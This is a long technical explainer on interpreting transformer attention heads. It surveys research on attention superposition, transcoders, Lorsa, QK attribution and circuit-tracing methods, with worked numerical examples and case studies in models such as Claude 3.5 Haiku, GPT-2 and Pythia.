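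Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explained how a two-head version can solve the task. One head always attends to the current token and promotes 4 after a 1 and 5 after a 2, as if a 0 had appeared. If there is a 0, the other head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of what the first head writes, so the two outputs cancel.

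Someone who studied only the first head would wrongly conclude that the model predicts 4 after every 1. However, two heads can follow many of these rules without error, whereas superposition normally involves some interference. Anthropic was therefore no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description.

A toy model that Anthropic described in January 2024 resembles superposition in MLP layers more closely. The researchers invented five attention units, each with its own attention pattern A and OV matrix W, and took the combined output of all five, passed through a ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), as the target. The model had to reproduce this with two heads. All it could learn was a pair of numbers m(i) for each unit, which set how much of the unit's pattern and OV matrix went into each head. Multiplying this out gives:

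output = ReLU( Σ (m(i) · m(j)) A(i) x W(j) ), summed over all pairs of units i and j

Here x is the residual stream, with one row per token. Only the terms in which i and j are the same unit are needed. The other terms are interference, because they combine one unit's pattern, which determines where to look, with another unit's OV matrix, which determines what to move. Avoiding interference would require five pairs of numbers that are all at right angles to one another, but at most two can lie in a plane. If the five were evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the dot product would be 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest.

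The trained model arranged the five units in a geometry much like the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*. This tended to happen only when the OV matrices were sparse, presumably because a dense matrix would spread each interference term over the whole output.

So two heads can hold five units in a setup designed for the purpose. The researchers supplied the five attention patterns, and the model only had to add them up. A real head has to produce its pattern from its own scores through a softmax. Luger and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether toy models like these, including Anthropic's, capture anything that occurs in real heads.

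### The multi-token transcoder

Jermyn and colleagues took the same idea to a real model in April 2025. Their multi-token transcoder is a sparse substitute for an attention layer, and each of its features works in three steps. An encoder computes the feature's activation a(j) at every source position j, much as in an SAE. The feature then mixes the attention patterns of the layer's existing heads, with one learned weight c(h) per head, and uses the mixture to carry its activations to the current position i:

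z(i) = Σ c(h) · pattern(h, i, j) · a(j), summed over heads h and source positions j

Finally, a decoder writes z(i) times the feature's output vector at position i. The transcoder takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show what information moves and where it goes, but not why the heads attend where they do.

The researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features were readable, including one that attended to whatever broke a pattern, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Features for induction relied mainly on known induction heads.

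They then trained a restricted version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse, and attended far more often between tokens with no apparent connection. The restriction should have made little difference to the number of features needed if every attention unit belonged to a single head.

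Jermyn and colleagues called this a moderate update towards attention superposition, and it is hard to justify a stronger conclusion. A feature that can mix heads can also subtract one from another, and many features had negative weights. Suppose one head does two jobs and a second head does only one of them. Subtracting the second head's pattern from the first's would isolate the other job, even though that job belongs entirely to the first head. Several heads doing the same job would also favour a feature that mixes them. Neither case requires a single behaviour to be spread over heads that also do other jobs.

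The transcoders also helped examine whether the QK condition (where information moves) and the OV condition (what information moves) belong together. A multi-token transcoder learns both conditions at once, whereas an ordinary SAE finds features in the residual stream without regard to how heads move them. If the two conditions were independent, the SAE's features should work just as well as the transcoder's.

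In one comparison, Jermyn and colleagues sent each SAE feature through whichever head moved it most in a given passage. The transcoder's features looked only slightly cleaner. In another, they trained a single-head transcoder that had to use an SAE's features. Its features were much harder to interpret than those of an ordinary single-head transcoder, and often attended broadly or did several unrelated things. Its error was somewhat lower when very few features were active, but similar or substantially higher otherwise. They concluded that the two conditions are probably coupled, so researchers should study them together.

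### Across layers

A unit might also span heads in different layers. To test this, Jermyn and colleagues trained three SAEs on the heads' value vectors in the 18-layer model. One covered all the heads of layer 4, another those of layer 10, and a third both layers. The joint SAE needed roughly half as many active features as the two separate ones combined, at the same error.

The researchers regard this as significant evidence for attention representations that span layers. It shows that the heads of the two layers have a lot of content in common, but a simpler explanation for at least part of the overlap is that both layers read from the same residual stream, where information from early layers persists. Their value vectors would overlap even if the heads used the content for unrelated purposes. The researchers also chose these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, so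 other pairs of layers may have less in common.

If units span layers, any tool that decomposes one layer at a time will recover only parts of them. He et al. acknowledge that their own method has this limitation.

### Counting heads per unit

Lorsa replaces an attention layer with thousands of simpler units. After training it on the small open model Pythia-160M, He et al. measured how much each original head contributed to each unit, averaged over more than a million tokens. They counted how many heads it took to account for over 90% of each unit. About half the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth three, and another eighth more than three.

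The paper's main text reports that about 25% of units are spread over several heads. This matches the share that needed three or more heads, but an appendix counts any unit that needed more than one head as superposition, which raises the share to about half. The share also depends on the cut-off, since a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head still counts as spread. Lorsa gives each unit only one output direction, so a broad behaviour such as copying appears as many units. Neither share therefore measures how many behaviours are spread over several heads.

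Even when a unit is spread over several heads, a researcher who looks at only one of them can still get roughly the right idea of what the unit does. For example, one unit performs induction for the word "you", such as after "thank" if "thank you" appeared earlier. Two heads in the same layer contribute to it almost equally, and both are already recognisable as induction heads.

### What would count as an example

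After their experiments, Jermyn and colleagues were more confident that attention superposition exists, across both heads and layers. A year later, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example. Both can be true, because a reduction in the number of active features is an average over thousands of features. It shows that combining heads helps to describe a layer, but it does not identify a particular behaviour, the heads that share it or what each head contributes.

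Luger and colleagues want an example of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear across a few heads together. The heads that help Claude 3.5 Haiku break lines do not qualify because, although they implement something complex as a group, each is interpretable on its own. The researchers would also welcome a more hidden case, in which several heads each seem to have an obvious function when they attend strongly, but their weak attention adds up to a further behaviour that no single head shows. A convincing example would also need an intervention showing that removing every head's contribution to the behaviour stops it while leaving the heads' other functions intact.

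The closest candidate for an attention behaviour spread over several heads comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and split its weight matrices into rank-1 pieces, aiming for only a few pieces to matter on any given token. The query matrices of a layer's six heads form one large matrix, as do the key matrices, so a single piece can span all six heads. In the second layer, no query or key piece was confined to one head.

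One query piece and one key piece in that layer, both active on nearly every token, together draw attention in several heads to the previous token and others just before it. Switching off the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Switching off any other query piece made no visible difference. The same query piece also combines with a key piece for punctuation, line breaks and brackets, and this pair draws attention to those tokens in most of the heads, at short range in some and long range in others.

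Switching off the shared query piece therefore disturbs both behaviours and can't separate them. To test the previous-token behaviour more specifically, the researchers subtracted only that behaviour's pair's contribution from the attention scores. The attention to recent tokens again disappeared across the heads. For the punctuation behaviour, they relied on the weights and on its pair's contribution to the scores in individual passages.

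These behaviours are each spread over several heads, and the same heads serve more than one of them, so they fit the broad definition of attention superposition. But Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim to have found attention superposition, because they reserve the term for a layer that performs more computations than it has heads. The previous-token behaviour also does not meet Luger and colleagues' criterion, because one of the heads gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and anyone who looked at that head alone would recognise it as a previous-token head.

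The same rule determines where the heads attend, but they seem to read from and write to mostly different parts of the residual stream. They could be parts of one wide unit or separate units that happen to follow the same rule.

A third behaviour in the same layer links verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it" or "there". It is mainly in one head, with a smaller share in another, so how widely behaviours are spread over heads varies a lot even within one layer.

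The decomposition is also imperfect. When the researchers kept only the pieces that mattered on each token, the model predicted text only about as well as the original model had 12% of the way through its training. The finding also concerns a basic behaviour, looking at the previous token, in a four-layer model, so it is weak evidence about the more abstract heads in the middle layers of a large model.

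Researchers outside Anthropic can now search for better examples. In June 2026, Lin and Chanin (2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*) announced a public version of HeadVis that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. The code Anthropic had released a month earlier could not rank all of a model's heads by how strongly they attend between two chosen tokens, which would help with this search.

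## Why does a head attend where it does, and what does a graph miss by not asking?

Researchers can ask why an existing attention head attends where it does without first settling what an attention unit is. Attribution graphs don't address this question because they freeze the attention patterns. The omission matters little on some prompts, such as the one about Dallas, where attention mostly has to carry information to the last word, but on others, where the heads attend is what most needs explaining.

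### What the frozen graph leaves out

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The frozen graph has a strong direct edge from "Sally" features at the first mention of the name to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model copied "Sally" rather than "sad" or "loved".

The graph for a multiple-choice question has the same gap. Haiku correctly answers B when asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The main path in the graph runs from features for "B" at the letter B to the output "B". The graph doesn't show how the model picked the right date, which is the only difficult part of the task.

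Kamath and colleagues write that this gap makes the graphs useless for many prompts. An edge between two token positions sums over all the heads, and chains of heads, that could have carried the information, so the graph doesn't show which of them did. It also doesn't show why those heads attended to that position.

A well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small illustrates how much a graph can miss when it doesn't explain attention. The model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers found that name-mover heads copy the right name to the output, while suppression heads steer their attention away from the repeated name. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repetition, and previous-token heads help the induction heads.

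Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, traced these connections with a method called UNPACK. It splits each attention score, and each MLP neuron's input, into contributions from earlier components, and works backwards from there. On 100 prompts they found all three of the connections that the earlier researchers had described:

| Heads that write the information | Heads that read it | Read through | Share of tracings in which it appeared |
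|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression heads | Name-mover heads | Query | 100% |
| Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Key | 98% |
| Duplicate-token heads | Suppression heads | Value | 95% |

An attribution graph would keep only the last of these connections, because freezing the attention patterns removes effects that pass through queries and keys. UNPACK needs no training and only one run of the model, but it identifies whole heads and MLP layers rather than readable features. Chen and colleagues tested it only on this task. A researcher who didn't know whether to look at queries, keys or values would also have trouble finding the connections, because early heads and MLP layers get large scores simply by lying on many paths.

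### Splitting a score into pairs of features

In July 2025 Kamath and colleagues published QK attribution, a method for explaining attention scores in terms of features. The score is bilinear in the residual streams at two positions, so the method can write it as a sum over pairs of parts, one from each position's residual stream.

They get the parts from SAEs trained on the residual stream at every layer. At the query position i, the residual stream is

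x(i) = Σ a(m) v(m) + b + e(i), summed over the features m active at i

Here a(m) is a feature's activation, v(m) is its decoder vector, b is the SAE's bias, which is the same at every position, and e(i) is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The key position j has a sum of the same form over its own features n. Multiplying out the score x(i)ᵀ W x(j) gives

score(i, j) = Σ a(m) a(n) v(m)ᵀ W v(n) + all terms that contain a bias or an error

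The first sum covers every pair of a query feature and a key feature. The number v(m)ᵀ W v(n) measures how well the head matches the two, and it depends only on the weights of the head and the SAE.

Suppose the second "Aunt" has two active features, "title before a name" with activation 3 and "relative" with activation 2. The word "Sally" has the features "first name" with activation 4 and "name of an aunt" with activation 5. If the head matches "relative" to "name of an aunt" with a strength of 0.3, this pair contributes 2 × 5 × 0.3 = 3.0 to the score. With invented numbers for the other pairs, the full calculation might look like this:

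| Query side \ key side | "first name" | "name of an aunt" | Bias | Error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "title before a name" | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 3.8 |
| "relative" | −0.4 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Bias | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Error | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| **Total** | 2.9 | 4.4 | 0.2 | −0.5 | **7.0** |

Pairs of features account for 6.5 of the total score of 7.0. The terms that include an error add up to only −0.5 here, but the method doesn't ensure that they stay small.

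Bias terms can also help explain where a head attends. On the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that the query-side bias interacts with features for names at the key, so the heads tend to attend to names whatever the current word is.

We can also use the table to predict the effect of removing "name of an aunt" from the key side in an experiment. This takes away the feature's whole column, so the score should fall by 4.4, to 2.6. The effect on the attention weight depends on the scores of the other positions. If the only other position had a score of 3, the weight on "Sally" would fall from 0.98 to 0.40.

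A real prompt has far more than two features on each side, so Kamath and colleagues list the pairs by size and read the largest. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already divided a score this way, using SAE features to explain attention in an example.

### Which heads carry an edge

An explanation of a head's attention is useful only if that head matters for the output. Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculate head loadings, the share of each graph edge that passes through each head.

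Working out which heads carry an edge is hard in a graph made of transcoder features, because an edge can span many layers. If a model has 32 heads per layer and two features are five layers apart, the information can pass through any of the 32 heads or stay in the residual stream at each layer. That gives 33⁵, or about 39 million, possible paths, without counting the different token positions where a path can stop on the way. A cross-layer transcoder doesn't help, since its features still affect one another across many layers of attention.

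The solution is to place features after every layer, so that no edge can pass through more than one attention layer. Kamath and colleagues tried this with multi-token transcoders and with SAEs on the output of each attention layer, but with both, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. They settled on SAEs that reconstruct the whole residual stream at each layer.

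An edge between features in adjacent layers then has three parts, which pass through the attention heads, through the MLP layer and along the residual stream. For a source feature s at position j and a target feature t at position i, the part that head h carries is

loading(h) = a(s) · a(t) · v(t)ᵀ O V v(s) · pattern(h, i, j)

O and V are a head's output and value matrices. For example, if the activations are 4 and 2 and the OV circuit links the features with a strength of 0.5, a head with an attention weight of 0.9 has a loading of 3.6. A second head with the same OV circuit but an attention weight of 0.05 has a loading of 0.2. Researchers can run QK attribution on the heads with high loadings and ignore the rest.

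The drawback is that the MLP steps are no longer linear, because information passes between two sets of SAE features through the model's own MLP neurons instead of a transcoder. The researchers must approximate this step by its gradient, which is accurate only for small changes around the prompt. Kamath and colleagues warn that the resulting edges may be hard to interpret or may hold only for that one prompt.

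In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured the error of such approximations in Pythia-70M, a small open model. Li set one SAE feature to zero and compared the true change in the next layer's features with the change that the gradient predicted. The median error was 0.739 times the size of the true change, compared with 1 for predicting no change at all.

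The main cause was that the set of active features changed, which happened in 84% of cases. The SAEs in this test keep only the 16 features with the highest scores, so a small change can switch a feature from zero to a substantial value. When Li recalculated which features would be active, the median error fell to 0.121, but predictions of the effect on the model's choice between a singular and a plural verb became less accurate.

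These numbers don't apply directly to Anthropic's graphs. With an SAE that has no fixed limit on the number of active features, features that switched on or off made up only about 5% of the change. Li's graph also uses the SAE's encoder to calculate the edges, which Anthropic's graphs don't do.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, avoided this drawback by keeping the transcoder graph. To find a head's share of an edge, they calculated the edge with and without the paths through that head and took the difference. They didn't have to list the paths, but they had to repeat the calculation for every head, or for every pair of positions within every head. This took several hours per graph even for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The shares also overlap, since a path through two heads counts towards both.

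### Aunt Sally

Kamath and colleagues applied head loadings and QK attribution to several prompts whose graphs had explained little. For "Aunt Sally", they found two steps.

In the first step, heads attend from "Sally" back to the "Aunt" just before it. Their attention scores come mostly from "first name" features at the query and features for a title before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", at the key. These heads write the information that the previous word was "Aunt" to the position of "Sally".

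The second step happens at the second "Aunt". The heads there attend to "Sally" because they attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. They therefore match on a category rather than an exact token, and then copy "Sally" to the current position.

To test this, the researchers reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" in the heads with high loadings, which were between 3 and 10% of all heads. They changed only the input to the QK circuits, so the information available for copying stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that those features determine where the heads attend on this prompt.

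The researchers suspect they had to change so many heads because other heads take over when the first ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. A test that switches off a single head could therefore show little effect even if the explanation of that head were right.

The explanation is still incomplete. If the text also mentioned an Uncle Bob, the match on aunts and uncles would fit "Bob" as well as "Sally", so something else would have to determine which name the head attends to. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the model might use position to favour the most recent name, but they did not examine this. Such use of position would be difficult to see with QK attribution in many models, because rotary position embedding adds information about distance outside the residual stream.

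### The multiple-choice question

Anthropic's researchers already had a hypothesis about the World War II question. They thought the model copies "B" to the position of "1945", where a "correct answer" feature is also active. A head at the end of the prompt would then use that feature to find the position and retrieve the "B".

QK attribution supported the claim about attention. A fairly small group of heads carried the edge. In the head that Luger and colleagues later studied more widely, the main interaction was between a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question and the key feature "correct answer". The query-side bias also interacted with "correct answer", so these heads always tend somewhat to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the model has to choose an option.

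Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. In further runs, they also added those features to the tokens of option A or option C. They say the resulting changes in the model's answer confirmed the mechanism.

QK attribution explains how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but not how it determined that 1945 was correct. In the graph, the "correct answer" features seem to arise from features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for "end of World War 2" in the question. The researchers could not trace the connection further because error nodes hid the inputs from other token positions. This earlier step therefore remains unexplained because of the limits of the SAE's reconstruction.

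### Opposites in French

Haiku completes "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand" ("big"). In the original graph, features for "small" activated features for "large", and Anthropic's researchers suspected that certain heads turn a concept into its opposite. They couldn't confirm this or explain why such heads would become active on this prompt.

Head loadings showed that a few heads carry these edges. Their scores depend on features for "opposite" at the query and, to a lesser degree, on features for adjectives at the key. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, the model became much less likely to output "grand" and started to output "petit" or near-synonyms such as "faible" ("weak"). Suppressing the adjective features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect. They think that at least two mechanisms contribute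 to the scores.

Draye and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 with the English prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". In the ordinary model, more than 40 heads were needed to account for 80% of the connection between "large" and the output "small". They also retrained a version of GPT-2 to use as few attention links as possible, and five heads were enough in that version.

They describe their results as agreeing with Anthropic's, but the agreement is partial. In the retrained GPT-2, the features for "opposite" acted on the keys, and the queries depended mainly on features for tokens in brackets or quotation marks. In Haiku, the "opposite" features acted on the queries. Both models use "opposite" to direct attention to the adjective, but a researcher could not assume that the details found in one model hold in the other.

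### Is a banana yellow?

The most surprising case was a yes-or-no question about the colour of a banana. Haiku answers "Yes" when the stated colour is yellow and "No" when it is red. The researchers expected the model to retrieve the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

Tracing the answer "Yes" backwards led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing "No" led to a feature for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from features at the word "banana", including rather generic ones for nouns. These inputs differed somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers.

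The difference lay in the heads. One group, which the researchers call concordance heads, carried the edge in the yellow prompt, and another group, the discordance heads, carried it in the red one. Both groups attend from the colour to "banana". QK attribution gave these signs for the contributions to their scores:

| Pair of features | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Positive | Negative |
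| Red and banana | Negative | Positive |

The QK circuit therefore checks whether the colour fits. Concordance heads attend to "banana" when it does and output a signal that the property is plausible, while discordance heads attend there when it doesn't and output a signal that the statement is discordant. A graph that takes the attention patterns as given leaves out this comparison.

The researchers then suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the prompt about a yellow banana, changing only the query side of these heads. Attention from the colour to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of even one head could also reverse the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger change than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues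 suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks to be accepted, but that one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

The same heads were involved when the task was to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. At "23", features for numbers that go up in steps of 5 interacted with the feature for "5". When the prompt contained 18 + 6 = 23 instead, the discordance heads attended more strongly. Again the researchers saw no clear sign that the model first computed the sum.

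The model may also calculate the answer in the part that the SAEs fail to reconstruct, but the interventions show that the heads' comparison is enough to change the answer. Evidence from the weights, which doesn't depend on any features, also fits the explanation. The eigenvalues of W, which indicate whether a head favours or avoids matching content, tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues still don't know which other properties these heads can check.

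### Why not another position?

A QK attribution explains the score for one position, but a head's attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. In the multiple-choice example, a full answer has to explain why the heads attended to option B rather than A or C. Moving the "correct answer" features tests this for the options, because the researchers knew which positions were competing. In ordinary text, there may be hundreds of candidate positions to check by hand.

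In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) account for competing token positions from the start. When a head attends from one token to another, they use a method called attention-causal communication (ACC) to look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest set of directions without which the attention would not have occurred.

Instead of SAE features, ACC uses the singular value decomposition of the head's matrix W. This turns the score into a sum over paired directions u(r) and v(r), each with a strength σ(r):

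score(i, j) = Σ σ(r) · (u(r) · x(i)) · (v(r) · x(j)), summed over directions r

The residual stream is also a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so each part of the attention score comes from a particular component and direction. Finding these parts requires no training and only one run of the model.

The softmax makes it hard to assign credit for the final attention weight. Franco and Crovella's poster on the method, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, describes a linear substitute for that weight, which they call relative attention. It is the score of the chosen position minus the average score of all the others.

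The average score of the other positions is a crude measure of how much they compete for attention. If the chosen position has a score of 6 and the others have scores of 0 and −10, the relative attention is 11. Raising the −10 to 0 reduces the relative attention to 6, but the attention weight only falls from 0.998 to 0.995. A component that kept this irrelevant position at −10 would therefore get a lot of credit despite barely changing the attention weight.

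*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) corrected this in a new version, ACC++. It treats each pairing of an earlier component with a direction as a separate candidate, called a signal. It ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the true attention weight, then removes them one at a time, recalculating the softmax after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation. Repeating this for every head that matters, working backwards from the output, produces a circuit for the prompt.

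When Gemma-2 2B completed sentences about Mary and John, its circuits averaged 688 components and 7,086 connections with ACC, but only 87 components and 215 connections with ACC++. Most signals used a single direction. The smaller circuits suggest that much of what ACC included came from the linear stand-in.

The results also show why it matters to ask what a head responds to. In GPT-2, one well-known name-mover head finds the right name in both of these prompts:

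- "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" (Kelly)
- "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" (Justin)

In the first prompt, the name mover attends to "Kelly" because four earlier heads mark it with a signal. A language model described this signal as representing the second item in a parallel pair. The signal can't work in the second prompt, where the right name comes first, so the head relies on more general signals about parallel structure. A researcher who knew only that the head "moves names" would miss that it finds them in two different ways.

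GPT-2's circuits depended mainly on the order of the names, but Pythia-160M's depended more on the wording of the sentence, so the finding did not hold across two small models even for one simple task.

ACC++ signals are less interpretable than these examples suggest. A language model wrote a description of each signal from the texts on which it was strongest, and a judge model checked whether the description fitted those texts better than random texts. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. The test is lenient, because a vague description can pass it.

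The removal test also measures only the effect on the head's attention, not on the model's answer. Franco and colleagues separately removed some of the signals from the model and often saw a measurable effect on its performance, but this was again on the sentences about who receives an object. ACC++ also can't trace a signal back through an MLP layer, so if the important signal came from one, the method doesn't show what caused the layer to write it. Transcoder graphs can trace signals through MLP layers, but they don't explain why a head attends where it does.

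### Testing a guess about a head

The contrastive method that gave the ranks of single behaviours in Llama 3.1-8B can also test a guess about what a head responds to. Lee and colleagues, who presented it at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, multiply each query vector q by a key vector k to get a table of products, q kᵀ. They average these tables over pairs that match on the property and over pairs that differ in it but are otherwise as similar as possible, and subtract:

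ΔC = average of q kᵀ (property matches) − average of q kᵀ (property differs)

Anything that doesn't depend on the property should cancel out. The singular vectors of ΔC then give the directions in which the head compares the property, and the number of large singular values gives its rank.

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on small attention heads they had trained on two artificial properties. When a head had enough dimensions for both, the method recovered the correct ranks. Swapping both properties between two keys moved all the attention from one position to the other. When a head had too few dimensions, it stored the properties in overlapping directions and the method no longer recovered the ranks.

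They then studied the Llama heads that recall which box contains a given object, using texts that list nine objects and their boxes. They isolated matching by the object's name with pairs of prompts that differed only in the object asked about. For matching by order, they shuffled the list and always asked about the same object.

In 1,000 new prompts, the researchers swapped the parts of the keys that represent name and order between the right box and a wrong one. Swapping either the name or the order moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the heads use both properties. It is also more specific than a QK attribution, which lists pairs of features and so still depends on how someone has labelled them.

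The method also shows how much of a score remains unexplained. Lee and colleagues split the query into a part for order, a part for the name and a remainder, and the three scores add up exactly to the original one. In their example, the remainder was visible at many tokens. The split also revealed small mistakes that the softmax would have hidden, such as a wrong box receiving some score because of its order. However, if the directions for order and name overlap, the result depends on which one the researchers remove first.

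Lee and colleagues would like to decompose the remainder automatically, but they expect this to be difficult because two parts of a head may draw attention to the same token, in which case the attention pattern alone can't show what distinguishes them.

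## Can attention be replaced by parts that people can read?

QK attribution and similar methods explain the attention scores of existing heads, one pair of positions at a time. A transcoder replaces a whole MLP layer with a large set of simpler parts, so that researchers can label each part once and use the label on every prompt. Several groups have tried to build a similar replacement for attention layers. Others have retrained the model itself to make its attention easier to follow.

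### A wide layer of simple heads

Jermyn and colleagues began with the most direct approach, an attention replacement layer with many more heads than the original, which they trained to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. A penalty during training favoured heads whose QK and OV circuits have low rank. If this had worked, each head of the replacement layer would have been one attention unit, and its weights would have shown both where it attends and what it moves.

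The penalty had to suit very different units. A skip-trigram needs only one direction in each circuit, whereas induction needs many. A penalty that was too strict would break induction into pieces, and one that was too lax would leave unrelated rules in the same head. The researchers arrived at this form, which they add up over all heads:

penalty = ( N(QK) · N(OV) )^β, with β between 1/2 and 1

N is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Suppose β is 0.75 and ten unrelated skip-trigrams each use one direction of strength 1 in both circuits. One head containing all ten has a penalty of (10 · 10)^0.75, or about 32. Ten separate heads have a penalty of 1 each, or 10 in total, so training favours putting the rules in separate heads.

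Now suppose an induction rule can match any of ten tokens and copy any of ten pieces of information. A single head again has a penalty of about 32. Splitting it into rank-1 heads takes one head for each pairing of a token with a piece of information, so there are 100 heads with a total penalty of 100. Training therefore favours keeping the rule in a single head.

Some heads in the replacement layer implemented specific skip-trigrams and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues mostly blame the training. They found it hard to run so many heads efficiently, the loss had many settings, and they had no clear way to measure whether one version was better than another. They thought someone could probably get the approach to work, though not easily. Their experiments therefore give little evidence about whether attention layers consist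 of such units.

### Decomposing only the output or only the pattern

An easier option is to leave the attention layer as it is and train an SAE on its output to the residual stream. Jermyn and colleagues found, as others had before them, that the features of these SAEs are broadly interpretable, including ones for induction and for succession, such as going from "Monday" to "Tuesday". The SAEs are also more convenient to train than multi-token transcoders because they need only one token position at a time instead of whole passages.

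The researchers added these features to attribution graphs alongside the features of a cross-layer transcoder. The extra nodes helped by showing the layer and token position at which attention had moved information, but the improvement was smaller than the researchers had expected. The new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

Attention-output SAEs can't explain why a head attends where it does, because they receive only the information that the heads have already moved. A feature might represent "say 'you', because 'thank you' appeared earlier", but nothing in the SAE shows why the heads attended to the earlier "you". Different heads can also contribute to the same feature on different prompts, so a researcher can't tell from the feature alone which head to examine.

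QK diagonalisation does the opposite. It ignores what a head moves and tries to reconstruct its attention pattern. One encoder turns the head's query vector into a list of query features, and another turns its key vector into an equally long list of key features. Each query feature interacts only with the key feature at the same place in the list:

score(i, j) ≈ q₁(i) · k₁(j) + q₂(i) · k₂(j) + q₃(i) · k₃(j) + …

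Here q₁(i) is the activation of query feature 1 at position i, and k₁(j) is the activation of key feature 1 at position j. With 1,000 features on each side, a researcher has 1,000 possible interactions to consider instead of a million. A softmax over the total gives the reconstructed attention pattern, which training brings closer to the real one.

No version with rank-1 features matched the original patterns closely while using few active features, even though the researchers would have accepted a normalised squared error of about 0.25, which is not an especially strict standard. In almost every version they tried, roughly 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the net effect on attention scores, however many features they provided. When they trained on one head at a time, the other features were usually never active. When they trained on all the heads of a layer together,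 about half of the other features raised the attention scores and half lowered them, so their effects cancelled out.

Jermyn and colleagues called this puzzling, because adding features to an SAE normally reduces its error. The induction features were quite readable, and many matched something subtler than a repeated token, such as surnames, syllables that start with C or K, or words for directions. Luger and colleagues later found the same kind of matching in the head that pairs similar sounds in a poem. QK diagonalisation thus described induction well but almost nothing else a head might do. Anthropic's next published method, QK attribution, explains the original heads' scores without learning a substitute for them.

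### Thousands of units, 96 attention patterns

Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) is a more complete substitute, because it learns both where to attend and what to move. He et al. presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Like the attention replacement layer, it learns to predict the original layer's output from that layer's input. The main difference is that each unit's OV circuit reads from a single direction and writes to a single direction.

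A Lorsa unit u has a value vector v(u), an output vector o(u) and an attention pattern. Its activation at position i adds up what it reads at earlier positions:

z(u, i) = Σ pattern(u, i, j) · ( v(u) · x(j) ), summed over source positions j

The layer then keeps only the K units with the largest activations at that position, and their outputs make up the prediction:

output(i) = Σ z(u, i) · o(u), summed over those K units

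For example, the unit for repeating "you", mentioned earlier, has a value vector that mainly reads features for the tokens "you" and "your", and an output vector that promotes "you". Suppose "thank you" appeared earlier in the text and the current token is "thank". If the value vector gives 5 at the earlier "you" and 0 everywhere else, and the attention weight on that "you" is 0.8, the unit's activation is 0.8 × 5 = 4. The contributions of the source positions add up exactly to the activation, so a researcher can see which positions the information came from.

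He and colleagues trained Lorsa on every layer of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B, using 800 million tokens of text for each model. The sizes per layer were as follows:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original attention heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Separate Lorsa QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa units active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters in the original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
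| Parameters in the Lorsa layer | 18 million | 512 million |

Ideally, each unit would also have its own one-dimensional QK circuit. But Lorsa's accuracy fell sharply when the researchers reduced the query and key dimension below that of the original heads. They therefore kept the full dimension, which is 64 in Pythia, and had each group of 64 units share one QK circuit. Sharing keeps the number of weights down, since each unit's portion of the QK weights is no larger than a one-dimensional circuit.

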